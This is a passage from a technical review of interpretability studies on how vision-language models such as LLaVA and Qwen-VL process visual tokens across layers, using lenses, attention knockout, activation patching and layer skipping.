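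The information about small objects is therefore mostly local, but this doesn't help decide between the carrying and computing accounts. The replacement happens before the first layer, so it removes both what the encoder found and anything the layers would have computed from it. Both accounts predict that the model will answer wrongly, either because the text positions have nothing to read or because the layers have nothing to process.

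The effect of the neighbours is just as ambiguous. They may have picked up information inside CLIP about the object, or the language model's layers may have recovered the object from its neighbours through attention. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to leave the connector's vectors intact and remove only what the layers add to them.

One small observation comes closer to this. In a photo of apples, the logit lens returned numbers, possibly a count of the apples, at background positions. Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens at those positions, and the numbers still appeared. Unless the average token itself translates to numbers, the layers must have produced them from other visual tokens through attention. This would be a case of exchange, but the model's description didn't change, so the answer may not depend on it. (A description doesn't need an exact count,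 so this is weak evidence against a use.)

### LatentLens on fifteen models

Krojer and colleagues compared all three lenses on 15 models. They built nine of these for captioning by pairing each of three frozen language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with each of three frozen vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, the last of which was trained on images without text). The other six were released models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including LLaVA-1.5-7B.

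Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether the words fitted the image. They gave it the photo with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, along with the five words from the lens. A word fitted if it named something visible in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the photo. A token counted as interpretable if at least one of its five words fitted. To check GPT-5's judgements, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves, and it agreed with their majority vote in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68.

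Averaged over all models and layers, the judge counted 68% of visual tokens as interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. In the nine frozen combinations, the logit lens share stayed below 25% in the early layers, then rose steeply in most combinations, reaching 60% to 80% in the late layers of the OLMo models. The LatentLens share was nearly flat, mostly between 60% and 85% from the input to the last layer. Someone using only the logit lens would therefore conclude that the tokens gain meaning with depth, even though most are already interpretable with LatentLens at the input.

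In the two released models with 32 and 34 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, an average of 33 to 35% of visual tokens were interpretable, which contradicts the abstract's claim that most are interpretable in every model at every layer. The average was 55 to 62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 78% and 86% in the two Molmo models from the Allen Institute for AI.

The comparison also favours LatentLens in two ways. Its reference words come from descriptions of photos, while the other lenses choose from the whole vocabulary, which includes fragments of computer code. And the judge received complete words from LatentLens, such as "belfry", but often only pieces of words from the others. These advantages can't account for the whole result, because with the same corpus and judge, LatentLens scored about 12% after 100 steps of training one connector and 71% at the end.

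However, a score well above 12% can still mean little. Krojer and colleagues trained another connector solely to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image. About 38% of its tokens still counted as interpretable, 34 points below the captioning model's score, but the matching words were a few generic ones that suit many photos, such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

### Input tokens that resemble text from the middle layers

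LatentLens can match a visual token with text from any layer, so Krojer and colleagues also checked which layer's text was most similar. In OLMo with SigLIP, visual tokens at the input mostly matched text from layer 8. They matched text from their own layer only once they reached about layer 8. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the closest text came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual tokens were in. In the released models, visual tokens at the input also matched text from later layers, although in Qwen2-VL-7B that text came from only layer 4.

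Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. Their explanation is that a word enters the model without information about the rest of its sentence and gains it over several layers, while an image patch has already exchanged information with other patches in the encoder. A visual token would then start out in a state that text reaches only after several layers. If so, the early layers may have little left to do for it, which fits Fan and colleagues' finding that visual tokens can skip some early layers.

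The closest text may still be a weak match. At layer 16, the cosine similarity between visual tokens and their best match was often between 0.15 and 0.4. Even at 0.4, the direction of the text vector accounts for only 16% (0.4 squared) of the visual token's squared length. The rest could hold position, texture, outlines or much else that short descriptions leave out, and LatentLens doesn't show whether the early layers process it. The stored text vectors also come from only eight layers, with none between 8 and 16 or between 16 and 24, so the layer of the best match is approximate.

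### New content or a new format

The flat LatentLens curve suggests that the rise under the logit lens may be a change of format. Suppose the output matrix has the direction (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". At layer 5, every cat patch has the vector (0, 1), which scores 0 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and every dog patch has (−1, 0), which scores −1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The logit lens therefore translates both as "dog". Layer 6 then rotates every vector clockwise by 90 degrees. The cat patches become (1, 0) and the dog patches become (0, 1), so the logit lens now translates both correctly.

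The lens's accuracy has risen from 50% to 100%, but the vectors at layer 5 already separated cats from dogs perfectly. A text position could have used them there with suitable key and value matrices. Text positions read visual tokens through keys and values, not through the output matrix, so such a rotation matters to the answer only if later layers need the new format.

The same problem affects text models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls it representational drift and reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some text models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper proposes the tuned lens, which applies a learned linear correction to each layer before the output matrix. Krojer and colleagues trained such corrections on the visual tokens of 2,000 images for four of their model combinations, but they barely improved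 on the logit lens or did worse. For OLMo with CLIP, the share of interpretable tokens fell from 34% with the logit lens to 25% with the tuned lens, while LatentLens reached 72%.

The early layers may still contain the content despite this failure. The tuned lens learns to reproduce the final layer's prediction at the same position, but the model isn't trained to make its predictions at image positions describe the image. The lens's correction can therefore be accurate and still return words unrelated to the patch.

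*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders instead of the output matrix. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and many of these directions correspond to a recognisable concept. Other researchers had trained one for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small text model from Google, and labelled the concepts. Venhoff and colleagues trained a linear connector between a CLIP encoder and Gemma, keeping both frozen. In the early layers, the autoencoders reconstructed visual tokens poorly, needed many directions to do so and rarely found concepts that matched the image. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26.

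Venhoff and colleagues concluded that visual tokens gradually turn into the language model's own concepts. But each autoencoder was trained on text at one layer, so the standard of comparison also changes with depth. If a visual token enters the model already resembling text from the middle layers, an autoencoder for layer 2 will handle it badly and one for layer 18 will handle it well, even if the token stays the same. That is plausible when the language model is frozen, because Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens in such models change little before the middle layers. The logit lens uses the same matrix at every depth, so its accuracy can rise only if the tokens change, though they need not gain information.

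*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that format matters. Like Venhoff and colleagues, the team trained linear connectors between frozen networks, but they also trained the connectors to produce visual tokens that the text autoencoders could reconstruct. With this second goal, visual tokens matched the format of text from the first layer. For Gemma-2-2B with DINOv2, the autoencoders found a concept that fitted the image about three times as often, on average, as they did without it. The encoder supplied the same features in both cases, and a linear connector can't add information about the image to them.

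The extra goal made visual tokens more readable, but its effect on performance was mixed. Gemma-2-2B generally scored slightly lower on standard benchmarks, while LLaMA-3.1-8B improved on most of them. Without the extra goal, the visual tokens in LLaMA-3.1-8B did not resemble text at any layer, as measured by the autoencoders. That model could still answer questions about images, so text positions don't need visual tokens to be readable in this way. This conflicts with LatentLens's results for the similar LLaMA3-8B, where the judge counted most visual tokens as interpretable throughout the layers. An autoencoder has to account for the whole vector, while LatentLens only needs the vector's closest neighbours to fit the image.

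Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, tested the reverse direction, from words to images. They took the vector of a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer of Gemma 3 4B and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its visual tokens pointed in a similar direction. Then they asked GPT-5 what the image showed. Given a hint about the category, GPT-5 identified more than half of the animals and 70% of the seasons in images made from layer 1, so a word and its picture must already have something in common at that layer.

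Before comparing vectors, Wybitul and colleagues subtracted an average from the text vectors and a baseline from the visual tokens, because a component shared by all vectors would otherwise dominate the similarity. A shift common to all the tokens can therefore change how readable they are with the other lenses. The experiment is limited because only animals were reliably recognisable without a hint, and optimised images may not behave like ordinary photos. A failure to produce a recognisable image is also inconclusive, because the optimisation may have missed one.

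### What readable tokens leave open

Later layers may add information to a visual token that is already readable at the input. The token may translate to "chair" from the first layer to the last while the layers add that the chair is behind a table, or that the patch belongs to the same chair as another patch. A lens that returns five words is unlikely to express this. In the frozen combinations that Krojer and colleagues trained, 45 to 50% of the words from LatentLens were nouns, and words for shape and texture each made up less than 1%. Their reference phrases also mostly describe objects, so the lens would tend to miss the relations between patches that matter in vision-centric tasks.

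Early in the training of OLMo with CLIP, visual tokens became less readable in deeper layers. After 1,000 steps, the judge counted 67% of them as interpretable in the first two layers it examined, but only 17% in the deeper ones, so the frozen layers had evidently moved the tokens away from readable text. After 6,000 steps, both shares were about 75%. The connector had therefore learned to produce tokens that stay about equally readable across layers, since the frozen layers don't preserve readability automatically.

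Readable tokens also don't guarantee good answers. In the frozen combinations, tokens from DINOv2 were about as interpretable as those from CLIP and SigLIP, but their captions scored an average of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8. The captions may have lacked information that the words don't capture, or the language models may have made less use of the information in the words.

Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words they found affect the model's behaviour. When a reviewer asked how they knew that the descriptions influenced the output, their short answer was "we don't". They had tried zeroing either interpretable or uninterpretable tokens to compare the effect on captions, but some language models behaved strangely and they considered the results too preliminary to publish. Even a clear result would have shown only which tokens matter, not whether the layers had improved them.

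Two other groups connected readable content to behaviour. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photos. They trained a classifier on how far above its alternatives the logit lens ranked the correct word, such as "red", at each layer, and combined it with a check for information about the object itself. By this measure, the correct answer was detectable in 84.4% of the cases where LLaVA answered wrongly and 70.0% of those where Qwen did. After allowing for classifier errors, they estimated the shares to be at least 77.5% and 61.0%.

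The layer at which the information became readable varied. It generally became clearer with depth, but in Qwen the material of an object was already readable in the early layers, while the readability of colour and object identity rose sharply near the end. The classifier combines all layers, so it also counts information that becomes readable only after the text positions have finished using the image. In some of the errors that Veikherman and colleagues attribute to poor use of the information, it may have become readable too late for the text positions to use. When they increased the text positions' attention to the object at every layer, the model corrected 25.2% of the errors where the information was detectable and 12% of the others. The information was therefore of some use, but most errors remained.

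Kravets and colleagues changed the visual tokens in 100 COCO photos. They subtracted the autoencoder's direction for an object, such as "cat", from the tokens covering it, or added the direction for a different object. A judge model scored each new description from 0 to 2 on whether it reflected the change and kept the rest of the scene the same. With DINOv2 and the connector trained for readability, the average score was 1.43 for removing an object and 1.46 for replacing one. With an ordinary connector, the averages were 0.22 and 0.06.

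Text positions can therefore use word-like directions in visual tokens if the connector has learned to supply them. They responded much less in the ordinary model, perhaps because it encodes objects in other directions, or because its visual tokens are longer vectors and the same change turns them less. The improvement did not extend to CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5. Its scores were 0.40 and 0.18 with the special connector and 0.46 and 0.38 without it. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to poor localisation. With CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, the token that most strongly activated an object's concept lay inside the object's outline box only 20% of the time, compared with 93% for DINOv2. So a word that a lens returns at one position may describe an object elsewhere in the image, even though Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 depends mainly on the tokens in and around the object.

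## Blocking text from reading the image

Readable content in a visual token matters only if a text position uses it. Several groups have blocked text positions from attending to the image in chosen layers to find out where the model needs this access. Their results also limit what any experiment on visual tokens can show.

### How attention knockout works

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout to study how two text models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts. The method adds a term M to each attention score before the softmax:

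weight aₜⱼ = softmax over j of (qₜ · kⱼ / √d + Mₜⱼ)

M is minus infinity for every pair of positions the experimenter wants to separate and 0 for the other pairs that the causal mask permits. Knockout thus extends the causal mask, so position t receives nothing from a blocked position j in that layer. To stop a question from reading the image, the experimenter blocks every pair of a question position and an image position, in all heads. Text positions could still pick up the same information one layer earlier or later, so most experiments block several neighbouring layers at once and slide this window through the network.

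Knockout also increases the remaining attention weights, because they must still sum to 1. If a question position normally gives 60% of its attention to the image, blocking the image multiplies its attention to everything else by 2.5. Some of the damage may come from this increase and not from the missing image.

Geva and colleagues point out that the method tests where information "propagates", not where it is located. When the experimenter blocks only text positions from reading the image, the visual tokens still attend to each other, pass through the feed-forward blocks and change from layer to layer as usual. Blocking attention among the visual tokens is a different experiment, which tests whether they exchange information. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) states that its version of knockout retains the image tokens. If blocking layer 10 ruins the answer,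 the answer depended on text positions reading the image keys and values at layer 10, but these may hold what the connector delivered or something that layers 1 to 9 computed.

In the two-patch example from earlier, knockout would give the same result for the model that uses exchange and for a carrying model with two attention heads in layer 2, one for each patch. Both models would need to read the image only in layer 2.

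### Short answers about photos

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues applied the method to four LLaVA models with 7 to 13 billion parameters in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024). They collected 5,525 GQA questions of six types, which range from choosing an object's material to naming what two objects have in common. They tested each model only on questions it answered correctly. They blocked nine layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. These changes don't measure lost accuracy, because a fall from 0.9 to 0.36 counts as a 60% drop even though the correct word may still be the most likely one.

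LLaVA-1.5-13B has 40 layers and produces its answer at the last position of the prompt. Blocking that position from reading the image directly made almost no difference, except for a slight effect on questions about an object's position. Blocking it from reading the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers. Blocking the question from reading the image had the largest effect. The probability fell by about 60% on average when the window of blocked layers was centred on layers 0 to 4. There was a second drop around layer 10, of about 21% for four of the six question types and less for the other two. Image information therefore seems to reach the question first and the last position afterwards.

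Zhang and colleagues then separated the patches covering the objects in the question from the rest of the photo. Blocking the rest of the photo caused most of the damage in the lowest layers, and blocking the object patches caused most of it around layer 10. They concluded that the question positions first take in general information about the whole image and then specific information about the relevant objects. This order is plausible because a question position needs a few layers to combine the question's words before its query can pick out the right object.

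The experiment shows which patches mattered but not what information they supplied, so calling that information "general" is an interpretation. Where the rest of the photo covers more patches than the objects do, blocking it also distorts attention more. The pattern seems unlikely to come from the unusually long vectors that may summarise the whole image, because leaving them out, about three per photo, did not change it.

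The depths are also approximate. A nine-layer window around layer 4 extends to layer 8, and one around layer 10 starts at layer 6, so the two overlap. Zhang and colleagues repeated one task with windows of 1 to 15 layers and found both drops, which gradually merged as the window widened. The early drop was smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B, blocking the whole image produced only one visible drop, although blocking the rest of the photo still had its effect in lower layers than blocking the objects did.

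When a question offers two possible answers, much of the visual information flows into those options. For questions about attributes and categories, Zhang and colleagues found that far more information flowed from the image to the correct option than to the wrong one around layer 10. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) similarly found that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B chose between two descriptions of a video, visual information entered mainly at those descriptions. They blocked all layers at once, so their result shows where in the prompt the information enters, but not at which layers.

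### Long descriptions

*What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) studied a more open task. The researchers gave InternVL2-76B, an 80-layer model, about 80 COCO photos with the instruction "describe the image", and repeated the analysis on LLaVA-1.5-7B. GPT-4 listed the objects mentioned in each photo's normal description and in its description under knockout. The F1 score measures how well the two lists agree, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. In about 95% of cases, people agreed with GPT-4 about whether a description mentioned an object.

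Kaduri and colleagues blocked InternVL2's generated words from attending to the image in any layer, and the model still reached an F1 of 0.4. It named the main objects but missed details and invented others. The generated words could get this information only through the instruction, which had attended to the image earlier. When the researchers instead blocked the instruction from attending to the image, the score was 0. They took both results as evidence that the instruction's positions store a compressed description of the whole image.

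The score of 0.4 supports this conclusion better than the score of 0. When the model scored 0, the generated words still had full access to the image, yet the model answered that it could not view images. It may have needed the instruction's positions to detect that there was an image at all, even if they stored little about its content.

To measure how much image information the instruction's tokens store, Kaduri and colleagues kept the vectors computed for "describe the image" and used them to answer yes/no questions from MME, a general benchmark for vision-language models. With only these vectors, accuracy was 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Adding the 5% of visual tokens that received the most attention in each layer raised it to 81%, compared with 85% for the normal model. Much of the detail evidently stays at the image positions until a later token reads it.

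The model needed the image only in some layers. When text could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, the F1 score was between 0.75 and 0.81. This is about as high as the method allows, because GPT-4's lists vary enough that even barely affected descriptions score only about 0.8. Blocking all access to the image from layer 40 onwards had little effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most of the transfer took place in layers 4 to 20 of 32.

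To find the layers that pass on fine detail, Kaduri and colleagues selected 231 objects that InternVL2 normally mentioned but left out when its generated words could not attend to the image. They checked whether attention from the words for each object peaked on the object or within one token of it. It did so 73% of the time in layers 30 to 40, 51% in layers 20 to 30, and at most 34% elsewhere. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the rate was highest in layers 16 to 24, at about 60%. High attention alone wouldn't prove that the model uses a token, but the model also stopped mentioning these objects when its generated words could not attend directly to the image.

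In this task, then, the model reads fine detail directly from the image at the positions of the generated words, while it barely needed to do so at the last position in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The prompts probably explain the difference. When the prompt is a question about a door, the model can collect the relevant details at the question's positions. "Describe the image" doesn't specify which details matter, and its positions can't attend to the words generated after them, so the model has to look up details as it writes.

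### What a model can do without and what it uses

If information can take two routes, blocking one may make the model use the other. This may be why knockout studies disagree. Neo and colleagues concluded that the last position reads objects directly from the image, while Zhang and colleagues found that the information goes through the question.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, compared knockout with activation patching, which replaces internal vectors with those from another run. They paired photos that had the same question but different answers, often by mirroring a photo so that left became right. At every layer, they then replaced the vectors at the question positions with those from the other photo's run, and left the visual tokens unchanged. If the model's answer fits the other photo, the model relied on the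 question positions. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-4B on natural images. The two middle columns show changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from knockouts across all layers.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Last position blocked from image | Question blocked from image | Answers that followed the question's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 97.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 | 3.3% |
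| Relation between two objects | 85.1% | −1.5 | −34.9 | 91.4% |
| Position of one object | 55.7% | +3.6 | −18.3 | 89.9% |

When naming objects, the model normally read the answer directly from the visual tokens, but it could still answer with this route blocked because the question positions also held the information. The knockout result alone would therefore make the direct route look unimportant. Information about relations between objects went through the question positions. The route also depended on the prompt, and listing the possible answers made object naming rely more on the question positions.

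Knockout can also miss information that passes through tokens left unblocked. Blocking the last position from attending to the question lowered the score on relations by only 1.5 points, even though the answers depended on the question's vectors. Salazar and colleagues suspect that the information passed through the formatting tokens around the question, which they had not blocked. Similarly, *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) blocked attention to sound and video together in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Blocking it from the question caused large drops in the middle layers, while blocking it from the last position had almost no effect. The last position may still take information directly from the sound and video when nothing is blocked.

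### Stages at the last position

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, studied the timing with linear probes instead of blocking. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B whether photos of dogs showed an animal. At each layer, they trained a probe to recognise the dog's breed from the vector at the last position. They then changed the prompt and tested the same probes on new photos.

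Each change targeted a different kind of processing. Replacing "image" with "picture" alters only the wording. Replacing "animal" with "plane" also reverses the answer. Asking for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no keeps the decision but alters its form. In LLaVA-1.5, none of the changes in wording or meaning had much effect on the probes in layers 1 to 4, but changing a single verb lowered accuracy by about 40% at layer 13. With the 1-or-0 prompt, accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then declined, which Yu and Lee interpret as the model first settling on an answer and then preparing its form. They divided the layers as follows:

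| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 1–4 | 1 |
| Combining the image with the wording | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Reasoning about the answer | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Answer decoding | 16–32 | 21–28 |

LLaVA-NeXT showed nearly the same division into stages as LLaVA-1.5, although it has about four times as many visual tokens and different training data. Yu and Lee therefore attribute Qwen2-VL's longer reasoning stage to the architecture of its language model. This remains a guess, because they tested only one Qwen model, and it also differs in its training and in how it encodes images.

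The stages describe only the last position, and no probe was applied to a visual token. "Visual grounding" here means that information about the breed has reached the last position and the wording doesn't yet affect it much. A probe trained on one prompt can fail when another prompt only shifts the vectors, so a fall in accuracy doesn't mean the information is gone. The difference between the models is still a good reason not to apply layer numbers from LLaVA to Qwen2-VL.

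### Why late changes look harmless

If no text position uses the image after layer 20 of a 32-layer model, an experimenter could freeze the visual tokens after that layer, replace them with noise or delete them without changing the answers. The result would be the same whether layers 1 to 19 did essential computation on the tokens or only carried them, so the experiment shows only that the late updates are unnecessary.

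Such results are common. Zhang and colleagues removed the visual tokens from the last 20 of 40 layers in LLaVA-1.6-13B, which left accuracy on six datasets intact and cut running time by about 40%. *V-CoLA* (2026) tested removal after different layers in a 32-layer model that partly uses a form of attention that needs less compute. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, the model scored 85.6 normally, 85.2 when visual tokens were removed after layer 24, 80.4 after layer 12 and 22.6 after layer 1. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, removing them after layer 1 only lowered the score from 92.2 to 83.7. Many of those questions barely need the image, so even early changes to visual tokens can look harmless on such a test.

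The layer at which text stops reading from the image also depends on the task. Salazar and colleagues replaced the visual tokens at one layer with those from another photo. Swaps after the middle layers no longer changed answers about relations, but swaps throughout the network changed answers that named an object. Deleting the visual tokens in late layers could still look harmless when the task is to name an object, because the question positions hold a copy of the information.

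A fair test of the two accounts therefore has to change visual tokens before text has finished reading them, using the same model, task and prompt. Layers before most of the reading are especially useful. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) reports that in layers 6 to 12 of LLaVA-OneVision, blocking text from the image does no harm but interfering with the visual tokens does. That damage can't come from text losing access to the image in those layers.

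## Letting visual tokens bypass whole layers

Attention knockout controls what text positions read, but each layer still updates the visual tokens. Layer skipping removes those updates over a range of layers. The experimenter copies the visual tokens from before the range to the layer after it. If the answers stay the same, the model can do without the skipped updates.

Most versions of the method also prevent the text from reading the visual tokens in the skipped layers. In late entry, for example, the text goes through the first layers alone and the visual tokens join it afterwards. A drop in accuracy may therefore come from missing updates to the visual tokens or from the text's missing access to them. Late entry is more informative when accuracy doesn't drop, because the model then needed neither the updates nor the access in those layers.

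| Method | What visual tokens receive in the affected layers | What text can read from the image there |
|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | All normal updates | Nothing |
| Masking attention to and from the image | Feed-forward updates computed from abnormal inputs | Nothing |
| Late entry, or skipping with knockout | No updates | Nothing |
| Freezing | No updates | Keys and values computed from the unchanged vectors |
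| Replacement by averages | The same update for every token and image | The same average value at every image position |

### Skipping and masking in LLaVA-1.5

*Unmasking the functionality of early layers in VLMs* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) compared late entry with masking on Visual7W, a set of four-option questions about photos, where guessing scores about 25%. In the masked runs, the visual tokens went through every layer, but the researchers blocked attention to and from them in the first few layers.

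| Layers affected | 7B, masking | 7B, skipping | 13B, masking | 13B, skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 57.9% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| First 4 | 37.0% | 54.9% | 37.8% | 78.8% |
| First 8 | 31.6% | 35.7% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| First 12 | 26.9% | 26.4% | 26.4% | 43.3% |
| First 16 | 27.6% | 28.4% | 26.8% | 40.0% |

The 13B model's score did not drop when its visual tokens skipped the first four layers, but masking the same layers cut the score by more than half. The 7B model's score fell by 3 points when the tokens skipped four layers and by 22 when they skipped eight.

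Masking does more damage than skipping, even though skipping removes more computation. Both methods keep the text from reading the image in these layers and the visual tokens from exchanging information, but skipping also leaves out the feed-forward updates. If masking hurt because the visual tokens missed an exchange, skipping should hurt at least as much. The extra damage must therefore come from what the masked layers still add. Their feed-forward blocks receive vectors without the usual attention output and produce updates unlike any in training, and passing the result to the next layer makes the problem worse. How abnormal these vectors are depends on whether a masked token can still attend to itself, which the paper's formula doesn't specify. Skipped tokens miss these layers' updates but reach later layers unchanged. Consistent with this, the 7B model's vectors stayed much closer to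 normal with skipping than with masking.

Blocking attention between visual tokens can itself corrupt them, so damage from the block doesn't prove that the tokens needed each other's information.

### Small changes and the wrong image

Hartman and colleagues conclude that the early layers act as "copying heads" for visual tokens. By their definition, layer ℓ is a copying head for a token if

d(xₗ₋₁, xₗ) < ε

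where xₗ₋₁ and xₗ are the token's vectors before and after the layer, d is some measure of distance and ε is a small number. The term comes from work on text models by Elhage and colleagues, where certain attention heads copy information from one position to another. Here it refers to a whole layer, feed-forward block included, and to a token that stays where it is. In effect, the definition is the no-change claim with a tolerance, and the paper doesn't say how large ε may be.

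Two measurements support it. Visual tokens changed little between neighbouring early layers compared with text tokens, and the logit lens's top word for a visual token at the first layer was still its top word at layers 2 to 4 more than 80% of the time. But small changes can add up across layers, and the logit lens can miss content encoded in an early layer's format.

A small change in the visual tokens can also matter a great deal to the answer. *Skip-It?* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, reports the average cosine distance between neighbouring layers' visual tokens on questions about documents and text in images. At layer 4 it was 0.007 in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 0.020 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so by this measure the early layers of LLaVA-NeXT do less. But when the visual tokens entered at layer 4, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 54.0%, while LLaVA-1.5's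 fell only from 57.9% to 56.4%.

In the workshop paper's last experiment, a causal test, Hartman and colleagues gave the model an unrelated image with the original question. At layer n, they replaced the unrelated image's visual tokens with those the correct image had produced at that layer in a normal run. Accuracy began to drop only when the wrong tokens stayed in place until about layer 7.

The paper presents this as further support for copying, but the replacement tokens had already passed through the first n layers with the correct image, so they included everything those layers add. The experiment therefore tests when the text starts to depend on the correct image, much as knockout does. The result would be the same even if the first six layers did essential work on the visual tokens. Testing for copying would require inserting the connector's original vectors at layer n, as late entry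 does.

The timing seems to conflict with the large drop that Zhang and colleagues found when they blocked attention from the question to the image in the lowest layers. But their window extended to layer 8, and they measured probabilities, not accuracy. A wrong image also distorts attention less than a block does, because the text still has image tokens to attend to.

### Late entry in other models

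In *Skip-It?*, Hartman and colleagues repeated late entry on more models and tasks. The table gives accuracy on general questions about images.

| Model | Normal | Entry at layer 4 | Entry at layer 8 | Entry at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.4% | 55.3% | 37.0% | 26.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.2% | 77.9% | 74.7% | 50.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 77.0% | 72.1% | 63.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.3% | 58.7% | 57.9% | 52.6% |

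The abstract describes early visual tokens as redundant across models, but Qwen2.5-VL lost almost 24 points at the first step, then less than one more point between layers 4 and 8. The losses should build up more gradually if each layer contributed its own share of visual processing, so something about the first four layers in particular seems to matter. They may move visual tokens into a format that the later layers depend on, or running the text without an image may disrupt the model in some other way.

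The paper also gives a mathematical condition for safe late entry. If the visual tokens enter at layer L, the error in the final vectors is at most

μ [ (L − 1)ε + δ (λᴸ − 1)/(λ − 1) ]

Here ε is the most that any layer changes the visual tokens, and δ is the most that the image can change the text vectors in one layer. λ is the factor by which one layer can amplify an earlier error in the text, and μ is the factor by which all the layers after L together can amplify it. The first term is the error from skipping updates to the visual tokens, and the second is the error from the text's missing access to the image. Late entry is safe when both are small.

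The bound helps separate the two sources of error, but it can't guarantee much. As a rough guide to λ, Hartman and colleagues estimated the spectral norms of the layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B and called them relatively small because all were below 25. With λ = 25 and L = 4, the factor after δ is 16,276. Even a tiny influence of the image on the text could then produce an enormous error within the bound, so the case for late entry rests on the measured accuracies.

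On captioning, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CIDEr score rose from 0.82 to 0.90 and LLaVA-NeXT's from 0.58 to 0.77 when the visual tokens entered at layer 8. *DeepInsert* (Choraria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models write shorter texts the later the image enters, and shorter captions may match the short human ones better. The higher scores therefore probably don't mean that the early layers do harm.

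Choraria and colleagues also tested whether training can make up for the skipped layers. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with late entry from the start and compared them with an ordinary model that met late entry only at test time. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photo, the scores were:

| Layer where visual tokens enter | Ordinary model | Model trained with late entry |
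|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| 4 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| 8 | 77.9 | 84.8 |
| 12 | 56.3 | 83.9 |

When visual tokens entered at layer 12, the ordinary model was close to guessing, while the trained one had lost only about 2 points. Later layers can therefore also do whatever this task requires. Fan and colleagues found that, in models of this kind, later layers take over refining the visual tokens. The trained model recovered less on other benchmarks. With entry at layer 12, it scored 55.2 on MMBench, compared with 66.1 normally.

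A model can thus depend on its early layers without needing them in principle. The computing account is about what a trained model actually does, so the relevant measure is how much performance the ordinary model loses when visual tokens bypass layers. But that loss includes the effect of giving later layers inputs they were never trained on.

### Skipping compared with knockout

Palacios, Basile and colleagues ran both skipping and knockout on the same layers in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* to separate the effect of missing updates from that of missing access. Their version of skipping copies the visual tokens past a range of layers and also blocks text from reading the image there. Their knockout only blocks the reading, so any extra damage from skipping must come from the missing updates.

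They averaged six benchmarks with 2,000 questions each and set the intact model's score to 1 and its score without any image to 0. This scale is an improvement because models can answer many questions correctly without the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B gets 39.1% on GQA without an image and 61.9% with one.

In all the models they tested this way, skipping the first six layers kept more than 90% of the performance that depends on the image. Scores fell to the no-image level only when visual tokens skipped about half of the network. The researchers then moved a window of five skipped layers through each model. Performance dropped most when the window was around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and layer 12 in InternVL2-8B, and hardly dropped when it was at either end. The most sensitive layers also differ in relative depth, lying about a quarter of the way through LLaVA-1.5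 and almost halfway through OneVision.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, skipping and knockout reduced performance in the same layers. The text tokens' loss of access to the visual tokens could explain that drop, so the sensitive window around layer 8 is not evidence that the model computes on its visual tokens. In OneVision, only skipping reduced performance in layers 6 to 12, so the text tokens later depended on something these layers had added to the visual tokens.

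This is some of the best evidence from layer skipping that language models compute on visual tokens. However, the skipped tokens could be missing only a shift that the layers add to all visual tokens alike. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to add the average update to the skipped tokens and check whether the damage remained.

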